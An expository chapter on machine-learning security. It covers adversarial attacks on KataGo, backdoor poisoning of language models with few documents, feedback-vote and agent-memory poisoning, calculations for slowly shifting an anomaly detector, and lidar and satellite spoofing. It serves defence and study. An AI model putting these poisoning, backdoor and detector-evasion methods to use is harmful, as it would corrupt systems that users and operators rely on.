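Supplying a model's inputs is often harder for an attacker than demonstrations suggest. CSET's *Securing AI*, a report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that published attacks on machine learning tend to ignore how the attacker would gain access, as well as varied lighting, noisy data transmission and redundant sensors. Anybody can hold an object in front of a car's camera, but few people can choose the X-rays that a hospital's model examines.

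Whether harm follows depends on the product, as with the photo album and the car.

Laplante and colleagues base their view of bias on poor learning and the harm that results. Their subject is critical systems, where the harm from a wrong output is easy to see, and they discuss attackers under separate headings. Spring and colleagues base their view on the role of an attacker. They accept that AI systems often embed biases and inequity, but class fairness among the attributes "other than security" and leave it out of their analysis. They do not try to prove that bias can never be a vulnerability, and their point about rare inputs supports treating it as one wherever an attacker can choose what the model receives.

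The two views differ when there is no attacker. For example, a bank uses a model with the error rates calculated above. Of 10,000 creditworthy people who apply in a year, 200 have credit histories from abroad. The model wrongly rejects 80 of these 200 and about 20 of the other 9,800. The 80 applicants are harmed even though no one has looked for the weakness or sent in applications to exploit it, so the harm doesn't depend on the premises about finding and supplying the inputs.

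A threat can be an event as well as a person, as with the snow, but a loan application is a different kind of event. Snow is a condition outside the car that the company would rather avoid, whereas the bank bought its model to handle loan applications. If ordinary use counts as a threat, every error is a vulnerability and the term means nothing more than "error". The CERT/CC definition leaves a little more room to count unequal treatment of applicants as a vulnerability, because it does not mention attackers, but the bank would have to treat equal treatment as part of its security policy, which is unusual.

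The bank's problem is therefore better called an unfair defect than a vulnerability, but that is no reason to give it a lower priority. An attack may never happen, while the bank can expect about 80 wrongful rejections every year. An assessment that lists only what attackers could do would miss all of them. Reporting channels for security flaws may also miss them, because few AI vendors accept reports about discrimination.

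The classification changes if somebody can profit from the error. Suppose the same shortage of foreign credit histories makes the model approve applicants with invented histories. Fraudsters can discover this by applying a few times, then submit as many false histories as they like. All four premises now hold, so the gap in the data is a vulnerability. The bank has to examine wrong rejections and wrong approvals separately, because wrong rejections mostly hurt applicants, while wrong approvals attract criminals.

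### How attackers beat KataGo

The best-documented evidence that attackers can find blind spots comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, learned by playing against itself, so its training data were its own games.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacking program played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It started against weaker, early versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. It could submit any position to KataGo's network and observe the response, but it could not read the network's parameters.

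The first version won by getting KataGo to end the game too early, when the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers blocked this with a fixed rule and repeated the training. The new attacker instead got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring.

Like other Go programs, KataGo searches possible continuations before each move, and "visits" measure how much it searches. At 4,096 visits per move, where it is much stronger than the best human players, it lost 97.3 percent of 1,000 games to the ring attack. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost 72 percent of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

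The attacker lost Go games to human amateurs, but it had found positions that KataGo misjudged, which Wang and colleagues called blind spots. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

Finding the ring attack took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, but people can use the attack without a computer's help. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the games and then won more than 90 percent of his own against a KataGo program on a public server. Once someone publishes a weakness, it may therefore be open to attackers who lack the computing power to find it themselves.

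Go is unusually convenient for an attacker, who can make any legal move and so can always supply the next input. The experiment shows that a system can perform very well on average and still have a weakness that an attacker can find. It cannot show how easily someone could do the same to an AI system in a bank or a car, where the owner may limit access and check the inputs.

### Attempts to repair it

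In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 percent of training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo, even when KataGo was limited to 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 percent of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

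In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence again, along with two others, and trained new attackers against each. The table gives the results at 65,536 visits because an attack's success depends heavily on how much KataGo searches.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| The developer adds known attack positions to KataGo's training (version of May 2024) | 56% |
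| An attacker and KataGo train against each other in nine alternating rounds | 42% |
| A different type of neural network, a vision transformer, replaces the usual one | 78% |

All three defences failed, though to different degrees. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attackers it had already faced. Another new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing power spent on the defended program, won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research group FAR.AI, reports a similar pattern for KataGo's December 2023 version, which lost to a new ring attack in 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536. More search and more training made the attacks harder but did not rule them out.

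The transformer experiment tested the cause of the weakness. KataGo's developer had suggested that the usual type of network judges groups of stones by a local method that breaks down on large rings. Because the transformer failed on rings too, Tseng and colleagues thought self-play was a likelier explanation. A program that plays only against copies of itself may rarely see certain positions, even over millions of games. They did not prove this, but it fits the general account of blind spots, in which the variety of the data matters more than the amount.

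They also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power. Finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much as the defence in the nine-round experiment. By contrast, a human beginner can learn to avoid the ring from a short explanation, and the small changes that defeated the retrained program make little difference to a person. Retraining the cars on one stickered sign would likewise leave them vulnerable to variations of that attack.

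### Poisoning a language model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a large language model learns from an enormous collection of text, most of it from the public web. Developers measure this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Since almost anyone can publish on the web, an attacker may be able to add documents to the collection without breaking into the developer's computers.

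The usual aim in this research is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests do not reveal the backdoor. In the ring attack, by contrast, the weakness existed before anyone looked for it.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that such poisoning was practical, and estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of the text that developers take from Wikipedia. The implications for large models were unclear, because researchers usually assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1 percent would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of moderate length.

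Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more clean text, as is normal practice, but the number of poisoned documents stayed at 100, 250 or 500. These documents linked a trigger to gibberish, an output that is harmless and easy to measure.

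The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

To check whether the result depended on the gibberish, the researchers ran a second experiment. They continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a trigger that made it switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1 to 5 percent, and again their number mattered far more than their share. The same was true in fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train a model on a smaller set of chosen examples. In that test, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Raising the number of clean examples from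 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

If the result holds more widely, larger data sets favour the attacker, who has more places to insert documents but does not need to insert more of them. But the pretraining experiments covered simple behaviours and models much smaller than today's leading ones. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, and they described earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In their German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The figure of 250 documents was found for particular models and a particular attack, so it would be a mistake to use it as a safety threshold.

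### Results from 2026

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) gives another reason for caution about a constant number of poisoned documents. Its experiments also used gibberish and language switching, here from English to French, and measured the effect at many points during training. A model's sensitivity to the poison depended on its size and on how far along it was in training. Souly and colleagues compared models at the same relative stage of training, so both sets of results can be right. To estimate the danger for a particular model, an analyst would need to know its training schedule as well as the number of suspicious documents.

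*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) looks at the web beyond Wikipedia, which accounts for only 0.067 percent of the documents in one modern collection of training data. An attacker may be able to place text on web pages that belong to other people. The text then has to appear in the copies of the web that developers collect, survive their quality filters and influence the finished model. Experiments count only the poisoned documents that are already past the filters, so a real attacker may have to plant many more.

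Poisoning can do more damage when a model can act. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines whether poisoned web text can make an AI agent, a model that uses tools and carries out tasks, take a harmful action even after all its later training. Earlier studies of pretraining poisoning had tested only chatbots' text output. The paper cites Souly and colleagues as evidence that such poison survives later training, but Souly and colleagues explicitly leave that question open.

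It also separates attackers by access. Anyone can publish a web page, but poisoning the later stages requires access to the developer's own process, for example through a contractor.

### Provenance records

A provenance record lists where each training example came from, who collected and labelled it, and any later changes. A digital fingerprint of each file lets the company check that nobody has altered it since collection.

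Such records can reveal unintended bias before training. For example, a count of recordings by month would show that the car company has none from winter. Records also limit the damage from poisoning. If the company discovers that one contractor falsified labels, it can find all of that contractor's work, remove it and retrain. Without records, it might have to discard or recheck the whole dataset.

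A record of where data came from does not show that its content is sound. A reputable website may carry text added by a stranger, and if the page was poisoned before its fingerprint was taken, the fingerprint will still match. For web text, the developer often knows only the address and the date of the copy. Provenance records also do little to reveal blind spots that no one has thought to look for. A complete record of KataGo's training games would not have pointed to its misjudgment of ring-shaped groups.

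### Filtering

Filters are designed to remove poisoned examples before training, usually by flagging examples that are statistically unusual or whose parts do not match. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for collections of images with text, caught an average of 98.44 percent of the poisoned examples in its developers' tests and wrongly removed 5.38 percent of the clean ones. The best competing filter caught 46.90 percent.

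An attacker who needs a fixed number of documents can respond to a filter by planting more. If a text filter matched the 98.44 percent, the attacker would have to plant about 16,000 documents for 250 to get through. That would usefully increase the effort required and might make the attacker conspicuous.

But filters perform much worse against poison that looks normal. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) judged most defences applied during training largely ineffective against stealthy backdoors and poison with correct labels. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found in its fine-tuning experiments that no filter that examined individual examples caught more than 6 percent of the poison. At that rate, an attacker who planted 266 documents would still have 250 left after filtering. These figures are illustrations, because the filters worked on different kinds of data, but they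 show how much a defence's value depends on the attack its developers had in mind.

Rare examples are unusual almost by definition, so a filter that targets unusual examples may deepen a blind spot while it removes poison. In the earlier calculation, the rare kind made up 2 percent of inputs. A filter that discards 5.38 percent of clean data could remove every example of that kind without changing its overall loss rate. *TraceGuard*'s losses of clean data also varied, reaching 16.17 percent in one test. The company should therefore check which clean examples its filter discards, as well as how many.

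### Tests by subgroup

The direct remedy for a misleading average is to calculate the error separately for each kind of input, such as cyclists with trailers, pedestrians at dusk or applicants with foreign credit histories. This can reveal both the bank's unfair rejections and the gaps fraudsters could exploit, as long as the bank reports wrongful rejections and wrongful approvals separately.

The test set needs enough examples of each subgroup to measure its error rate accurately. A random test set of 1,000 inputs contains about 20 of the rare kind, and if the observed error rate on those 20 is 40 percent, the margin of error is roughly 21 percentage points. With 500 examples, the margin is about 4 points. A random set would need 25,000 inputs to include that many, so the company has to collect the rare examples deliberately.

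Choosing the subgroups is harder. Five kinds of lighting, four of weather and six of road user already make 120 combinations, and the dangerous one may involve something not on the list. Before 2022, a tester of KataGo would have had no reason to create a category for large rings. Training an attacker, as Wang and colleagues did, can find weaknesses that no tester has named. But it takes a lot of computation, and if one attacker finds nothing, a different one still might, as later attacks on the repaired versions showed.

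Subgroup tests are even less likely to reveal a backdoor. In the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, the poisoned models behaved normally on ordinary requests and on requests with a phrase that resembled the trigger. To find the backdoor, a tester would have to include the exact trigger, which only the attacker knows. Because a model could pass every subgroup test and still contain a backdoor, a developer who relies on untrusted data has to limit the actions that the model's output can cause.

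## Algorithms that keep learning after release

An attacker who wants to poison a model before its release must act before the developer stops collecting data and freezes the parameters. Many systems keep learning after release, and an attacker can try to poison these for as long as they are in use.

The car company could run its perception model in several ways. A fixed model stays the same until the company replaces it. With periodic retraining, the company collects data from the cars and trains a new version, perhaps every month. Online learning updates the model from new data while it is in use, in the extreme case after every input. In a fourth arrangement, common in AI agents, the parameters never change, but the system saves notes to a memory and adds them to the model's later inputs.

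| Arrangement | Who can influence the next version | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | Only people with access to the developer's data or software | At the next release, if there is one |
| Periodic retraining | Anyone whose recordings, messages or ratings the developer collects | At the next retraining, after days or months |
| Online learning | Anyone who can send an input that the algorithm learns from | From the next input |
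| Fixed model with a memory | Anyone whose text the system may save, including the writers of web pages and emails it reads | The next time the system reads the note |

One product can combine several of these. A chatbot's developer may retrain it every few months on users' ratings while the chatbot also keeps notes about each user.

### Why an assessment expires

An analyst tests a particular version of a model. If the model learns overnight, the cars drive the next morning with a version that nobody has assessed, and the estimate of V in the risk formula still describes the previous one. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written largely by US Defense Department staff, applies this concern to periodic retraining as well as online learning. It recommends continuous monitoring, repeated tests and configuration control, which means tracking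 exactly which version is in use and how it came about. It also argues that any declaration that a system is safe enough should depend on this work continuing.

Learning in use also turns ordinary input into training data. A doctored road sign can fool a fixed model only while the sign is in view, but if the cars learn from what they see, it may also change how they later read other signs, in streets the attacker has never visited. Anyone who can put something in view of the cars can therefore contribute to the training data. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter on AI for the US Air Force, says that retraining after deployment adds to the attack surface.

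Access controls on the stored data don't solve this. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) compares the attacker to someone with permission to append to a file but not to overwrite it. The attacker doesn't need to break in or alter existing records, because the system is designed to accept new data.

### How far can an attacker move an average?

*Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010), a shorter paper on the same work, calculates what this kind of attacker can achieve against one of the simplest learning systems, an anomaly detector that averages past data and flags anything too far from that average. Security teams use such detectors to find unusual network traffic, including attacks that nobody has seen before.

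Suppose the water utility installs such a detector to protect the pump's control computer. For simplicity, the detector looks only at the length of each message. It has seen 1,000 messages with an average length of 500 bytes, and it flags any message that differs from the average by more than 100 bytes. Every message that passes goes into the average.

An intruder wants to send a harmful message of 800 bytes. The detector flags any message whose length is more than 100 bytes from the average, which is currently 500 bytes. For the message to pass, the intruder has to raise the average to 700 bytes. The 100-byte limit is the detector's radius, r, so the average has to move by two radii. Kloft and Laskov call this distance D.

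The intruder makes the fastest progress with messages exactly at the limit. The first is 600 bytes long. If the detector keeps all its history, the average becomes 500.1, so the next message can be 600.1 bytes long. Each message moves the average a little less than the one before, because it is one among a growing number. If every new message comes from the intruder, then after i messages the average has moved by

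D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

radii, where n is the number of messages at the start and ln is the natural logarithm. For large n the two sides are almost equal. Solving for i gives the number of messages that the intruder needs:

i ≈ n(e^D − 1)

With n = 1,000 and D = 2, that is about 6,400. The effort grows exponentially with the distance, which helps the utility.

The result changes if the influence of older messages fades. In the version that is easiest to analyse, every new message has a weight of 1/n, however many have come before. Each of the intruder's messages then moves the average by r/n, so D = i/n and the intruder needs only nD messages, or 2,000 in the example.

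| Distance D, in radii | Messages needed, all history kept | Messages needed, fixed weight of 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

A sliding window that deletes its oldest message each time is even weaker. Once the average has reached 550 bytes, the intruder can send 650 bytes while the detector deletes a legitimate message of about 500, which moves the average by 0.15 bytes instead of 0.1. If the legitimate messages in the window average 500 bytes, the intruder needs about 1,160 messages for D = 2. Kloft and Laskov also tried deleting whichever old point most resembles the new one, which keeps the stored data varied. In their simulations, the attacker's progress was still linear, and it was faster when more features were measured.

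The first row of the table matters most in practice. Kloft and Laskov tested the detector on 2,950 ordinary requests to a German research institute's web server and on 20 kinds of real attack. All 20 lay less than 0.18 radii outside the detector's limit. At that distance, an attacker has to send about 17 extra messages if the detector keeps all its history. The exponential protection only helps against inputs that look very different from normal ones, which competent attackers try to avoid sending.

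### When honest users send data too

An intruder rarely controls all the traffic. Suppose the intruder sends a share ν of the messages, and the honest ones still average 500 bytes. With the fixed weight of 1/n, each of the intruder's messages pushes the average by r/n. Each honest message pulls it back by D × r/n on average, so the pull grows as the average moves away. The two forces balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, which gives

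D = ν/(1 − ν)

This is the furthest the intruder can expect to get, however many messages they send. With 10 percent of the traffic, the limit is 0.11 radii, or 11 bytes. A larger window makes the intruder wait longer but does not lower the limit, because the window size n does not appear in the formula.

Kloft and Laskov calculated that an attacker would need to supply between about 5 and 15 percent of the traffic for the 20 real attacks. They simulated one attack with a calculated threshold of 15.2 percent, and it succeeded with 16 percent of the traffic and failed with 14. Fifteen percent of all requests is a lot for a busy website, but a control computer at a small water plant may receive so few messages that an intruder could easily supply that share.

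By the same formula, an intruder would need more than two thirds of the traffic to reach D = 2. That figure is too high, because the formula assumes that the detector keeps accepting every honest message. If the average moved to 700 bytes, the detector would accept only messages between 600 and 800 bytes and would flag a typical honest one. Honest messages would then stop pulling the average back.

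Kloft and Laskov's longer report deals with this by limiting false alarms. If the detector flags more than a share α of honest data, it returns to a saved safe state and stops updating for a while. The intruder's limit is then at most

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With ν at 10 percent and α at 1 percent, this is about 0.12 radii, only slightly more than before.

### Fast adaptation helps attackers too

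A detector that gives equal weight to every message in its history is hard to manipulate partly because it adapts slowly to any change, including legitimate ones. Suppose it has averaged the size of a million messages when the utility installs new control software, and legitimate messages grow from 500 to 560 bytes. The average would take another million messages to get halfway, to 530. If each new message instead had a fixed weight of 1/1,000, it would take about 700.

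A larger window does not remove the conflict. The detector needs about 0.7n honest messages to get halfway to a new normal, and an intruder with full control needs 2n messages to move it by two radii, so doubling n doubles both. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise, which makes sense if the utility changes its software every few years and would notice thousands of strange messages. It would be much less suitable for a shop's website, where traffic can change within a day.

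The detector cannot distinguish a legitimate change from a deceptive one because it receives only numbers. To treat them differently, the utility needs other information, such as who sent the messages or whether it has just installed new software. The protections described below mostly add such information.

The formulas apply to one simple detector. Kloft and Laskov also assumed that the attacker knows the algorithm and its state exactly, which is cautious but not always realistic. Nobody has an equivalent formula for a language model, which has billions of parameters.

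### Tay

Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American, is the best-known failure of a system that learned from the public. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and advertised that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. In the Fortune article *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, Ingram (2016) called it an experiment in real-time machine learning. Some users sent Tay racist and sexist statements, and it began posting similar ones. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a coordinated attack by a small group that had exploited a vulnerability.

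The evidence that Tay's online learning was poisoned is mixed, although people often cite Tay as an example. Many of Tay's worst tweets repeated users' words because the users had told it to. A program can do that without learning anything, and Microsoft never made clear whether repetition was a built-in feature. Other offensive replies, including one that denied the Holocaust, came without such an instruction and could have come from new learning or from the original training data. Tay is good evidence that strangers will test a public system within hours, but it is of little use for estimating how quickly they can change a model's parameters.

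### Users' votes as training data

Today's chatbots mostly learn from users through periodic retraining. Users press a button to approve or reject a response, and the developer later trains the model to produce more responses like the ones they approved. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes such a system for the Meta AI chatbot. Users can give a response a "Love" reaction, and a separate model learns to predict which responses will receive one. The developers then train the chatbot using these predictions, along with helpfulness and safety scores from other models.

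Only about 0.1 percent of the chatbot's messages receive a "love" reaction, so active users have a great deal of influence. Someone who marks 100 responses supplies as many positive examples as ordinary users do over 100,000 messages. The training can also go wrong without any attack. Users seldom gave a "love" reaction to a refusal, even a correct one, so the model that predicts reactions sometimes penalised the chatbot for refusing when it should have.

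*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a user teaches a model a falsehood by voting on its responses. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then approves the response if it is the false one. Because the model has written the falsehood itself, the attacker can vote for it, and the next round of training makes it more likely. The paper challenges developers' reasons for considering this feedback low-risk, which were that a single user's votes are a tiny part of the total, that the training seemed to change a model's tone more than its knowledge, and that users vote only on text the model wrote and so cannot insert their own.

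Hillel and colleagues first measured the largest effect they could get by placing poisoned examples directly in the training data, which an ordinary user cannot do. They trained a model with seven billion parameters on 2,000 examples, 10 percent of them poisoned. After training, the model chose the false statement in 97 percent of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93 percent of open-ended answers. Its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 percent. They then limited the attacker to prompts and votes. They report that, with two different training methods, the attacker could still plant invented facts and false financial news and make the model write insecure code.

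The 97 and 93 percent success rates come from an experiment with privileged access, so they are an upper bound on what an ordinary user could achieve. One person would also struggle to supply 10 percent of the feedback on a popular chatbot, but it is not known whether an attack needs that large a share. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for other kinds of training, the 200 examples in this experiment might still work among millions of honest votes. If the share matters more, as it does for the anomaly detector, they would have almost no effect. Developers who train their systems on user votes have a strong reason to test this.

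### Agents that write to a memory

An AI agent can be corrupted even if nobody retrains its model. Suppose the water utility has an agent that handles orders and saves useful facts for later. A forged email states that the chlorine supplier has a new bank account, and the agent makes a note of it. A month later, the agent reads the note and pays an invoice into the wrong account. By then the email is no longer in the agent's input, and the model file is still identical to the one the utility tested.

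MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an entry in its catalogue of attacks on AI, describes two ways an attacker can persistently change an agent's behaviour. The attacker can get the model to save instructions or preferences in its memory, or can write messages in a conversation that the model will later reread. The effect of an ordinary prompt injection, by contrast, ends with the task. The entry shows that specialists take the technique seriously, but it does not measure how often the technique works, so an analyst would have to test that on the agent in question.

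The number of people at risk depends mainly on who shares the memory. One forged email affects one employee if each employee's agent has its own memory, but it can affect the whole utility if all the agents read the same notes. Memory also makes repair easier in one respect, because deleting a bad note takes a second, while retraining a model may take weeks. But somebody has to find the note first, so the system should record where each one came from. The utility also has to trace any payments the agent made while the note was in memory.

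### Limits and delays

The formula for the anomaly detector suggests limiting how much of the training data any one user can supply. The easiest of the 20 real attacks needed 5.5 percent of the traffic, so an attacker held below 5 percent should have failed with all of them. But a system can only limit accounts, and one person may have many. If each account may supply 1 percent of the data, an attacker with ten accounts can supply 10 percent. The limit works best where accounts are hard to get, as with employees or paying customers, and worst on an open website. For language models, a limit on each user's share may protect less than it appears to, because researchers don't yet know whether an attack depends on the attacker's share of the training data or on the number of examples the attacker supplies.

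Developers can also hold new data for a few days or weeks before the model learns from it. The delay does not reduce the amount of poisoned data, but it gives staff time to notice, for example, that 50 new accounts all approved the same strange claim. A one-day delay would have outlasted Tay's entire first release, though it would not have prevented the tweets in which Tay merely repeated its users. A delay also makes the model slower to adapt, even when no one is attacking it.

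### Tests and rollback

Before releasing an updated model, the developer can compare it with the old one on examples kept out of training and reject it if it does worse. The National Academies' chapter recommends such tests, along with monitoring the system in use, against attacks that damage general performance, but describes the tests as inadequate against backdoors.

Poisoned votes can get through testing just as easily. In the experiment by Hillel and colleagues, a developer who looked only at the general knowledge score would have seen a drop of 0.3 percentage points and probably released the model. A test reveals a particular harm only if it includes examples of it. The water utility knows that 800-byte messages are dangerous, so it could check after every update that its detector still flags them. It would miss a shift towards very short messages unless it had thought to test for that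 too.

If a bad update gets through, the developer can restore an earlier version (rollback). This requires saved versions and some idea of when the trouble began, which is hard to determine when the attacker works slowly. If the intruder raises the detector's average from 500 to 700 bytes at a steady rate over a year, last month's version already has an average of about 683, so restoring it reverses little of the change. The utility should therefore keep at least one version from before the learning started. It also has to remove the intruder's messages from the stored data, or the next retraining will bring the problem back.

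Kloft and Laskov's rule makes rollback automatic, but a genuine change in normal traffic can also trigger it. When the utility installs its new control software, legitimate messages become longer and false alarms increase. The detector then reloads its old state and stops learning, just when it needs to adapt to the longer messages, so someone has to be able to override the rule.

### Change-control plans for medical devices

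A regulator's assessment of one version of a product does not cover the next version the manufacturer wants to sell. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews a significant change to a medical device before the manufacturer can market the changed device. For devices that contain AI, the FDA also accepts a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews together with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but a significant change outside the plan still needs one.

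For example, a company that sells software for finding strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require the new version to find at least as many strokes as the old one on a fixed set of scans, and set out what happens if it finds fewer. The FDA would then have reviewed the procedure for producing each new version, which is about as much as anyone can assess in advance.

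This fits periodic retraining well, but it is harder to apply to a model that learns after every scan, because the company would have to run its tests automatically and constantly. The tests in a plan can also miss dangerous changes. If a hospital's records contain poisoned examples that affect one rare type of stroke, an update could meet every target and still be dangerous. The plan should therefore cover where the new data come from, as well as how the new model performs.

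### The risks of a frozen model

A model that is never updated avoids these difficulties, but it gets worse as the data it receives becomes less like its training data. According to the National Academies' chapter, these changes are often gradual, such as dirt building up on a sensor or a landscape changing in satellite images. An update to a sensor's software can have the same effect. Models usually give no warning because they cannot reliably recognise unfamiliar data, and the chapter calls detecting these shifts a major challenge.

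Freezing a model also creates security risks. An attacker can study a model that never changes for as long as they like, and an attack that works once will keep working. A frozen anomaly detector also raises more false alarms as legitimate traffic changes, until the operator starts ignoring it or switches it off, and an intruder can then go unnoticed without having to shift the detector's average.

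The objection is a good reason to update a system, but updating need not mean learning from every input as it arrives. For most systems, periodic retraining on checked data is the better choice. Online learning is preferable only when conditions change faster than people can check new data and outsiders supply little of that data. Feedback loops can arise even without an attacker, so the developer has to watch for them, and the EU's AI Act requires this for high-risk systems that continue to learn.

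The rental company could retrain its perception model every month, using recordings from its own cars and labels from more than one contractor. A month may be too long to wait if the city opens a tram line next week. The company can leave the model unchanged and have the cars avoid the tram's street or drive slowly there until a tested version is ready.

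## Sensors and the data they deliver

A model with sound training data and unchanged parameters can still give a wrong output if a sensor gives it a wrong measurement. An attacker may not need access to the owner's computers to cause a wrong measurement. The National Academies' chapter notes that an adversary can change the environment so that a model misclassifies an object, but it describes computer access as the most likely route for an attack, so an analyst has to examine both routes.

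### From a laser pulse to the model

Suppose a pedestrian stands 30 metres ahead of one of the rental company's cars. The car's lidar emits a laser pulse and times the echo. The distance is

d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time the pulse takes to go out and come back. An echo after 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) means 30 metres. But as *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) explains, a basic lidar cannot tell its own echo from any other light that arrives while it is listening. If someone else's pulse arrives after 100 nanoseconds, the lidar may report an object 15 metres away.

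The sensor's electronics convert the returning light into numbers, and many such measurements together form a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of points. Preprocessing software removes stray points and corrects for the car's own movement during the scan. Fusion software then combines the lidar data with data from the cameras and radar, and the model receives the result. (In some designs, each sensor has its own model and fusion comes afterwards.)

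| Step | How someone could interfere | Is a computer break-in needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Block the light, add false pulses or put up a mirror | No |
| Sensor | Disturb a motion sensor with sound, or hide malicious software in the unit | Not for sound; the software requires access to the unit or its supply chain |
| Conversion to digital data | Disturb the circuits with radio waves | No |
| Preprocessing | Cause a false position that upsets the correction for movement, or change the program | Only to change the program |
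| Fusion | Mislead the sensor that the program trusts most, or change the program | Only to change the program |
| Model input | Place an object that the model misreads, or overwrite the data | Only to overwrite the data |

Some of these attacks are much harder than others. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on automated cars, ground robots and drones, describes how sound at the right pitch can make a motion sensor register movement that never happened. The attacker has to be close and aim precisely, and background noise or a different sensor mounting can spoil the effect. In *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), researchers used radio waves to add points to a lidar's data, remove points or switch the unit off. Their signal generator and amplifier cost about $52,000.

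Malware inside the sensor avoids some of these difficulties. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) examines sensor malware that an outsider can activate with a signal. It points out that all the external attacks on lidar require continuous interaction with the sensor, which is hard to maintain when the target is moving.

Timing errors can be dangerous too. When Zhang and colleagues delayed correct lidar measurements from a recorded drive by one second, a widely used fusion program missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead.

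### Jamming, spoofing, misleading objects and faults

Jamming overwhelms a sensor, so its measurements are missing or useless. Spoofing gives it a false signal, which it registers as if it were genuine. When an object is made to mislead a model, such as a stop sign with stickers on it, the camera records the object correctly but the model misinterprets the image. A written sign used for prompt injection is another example. Sensors can also fail without an attacker, because of dirt, fog or a broken part.

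Satellite navigation shows the difference between jamming and spoofing. A receiver calculates its position from the timing of weak signals from several satellites. A jammer blocks these signals with noise, so the car loses its satellite position but can usually detect the loss. A spoofer imitates the signals, so the receiver reports a false position without any sign of a fault. In a "carry-off" attack, the false signals gradually overpower the real ones, and the reported position drifts away without a sudden jump. Ships' crews and airline pilots have encountered both kinds of interference near war zones.

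Zhang and colleagues think spoofing satellite positioning has a limited effect on cars, because it is often accurate only to within metres and cars compare the satellite position with data from motion sensors, lidar and cameras. But a small error can matter, because other parts of the software rely on the car's position. In one of their simulations, an error of less than a metre made the software predict that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car.

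Researchers do not always use the terms "spoofing" and "jamming" in the same way. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) uses "spoofing" both for adding false points to a lidar's data and for removing real ones. The strongest removal attacks flood the receiver with pulses, which is closer to jamming. The distinction affects what the owner can do, because jamming is easier to notice. The flood of pulses leaves a recognisable random pattern, which software could respond to by slowing the car. Recovering a pedestrian hidden by the attack is much harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the resulting point cloud as nearly random noise from which nobody can recover the original scene, so it uses the full waveform, a more complete record of the returning light.

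Mirrors are difficult to classify. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that a mirror can add an obstacle to a lidar's data or remove one, without a laser or any electronics. The mirror sends the light along a path that the distance formula does not account for. Because the light is the lidar's own, a lidar that checks whether each pulse is its own would accept the reflection.

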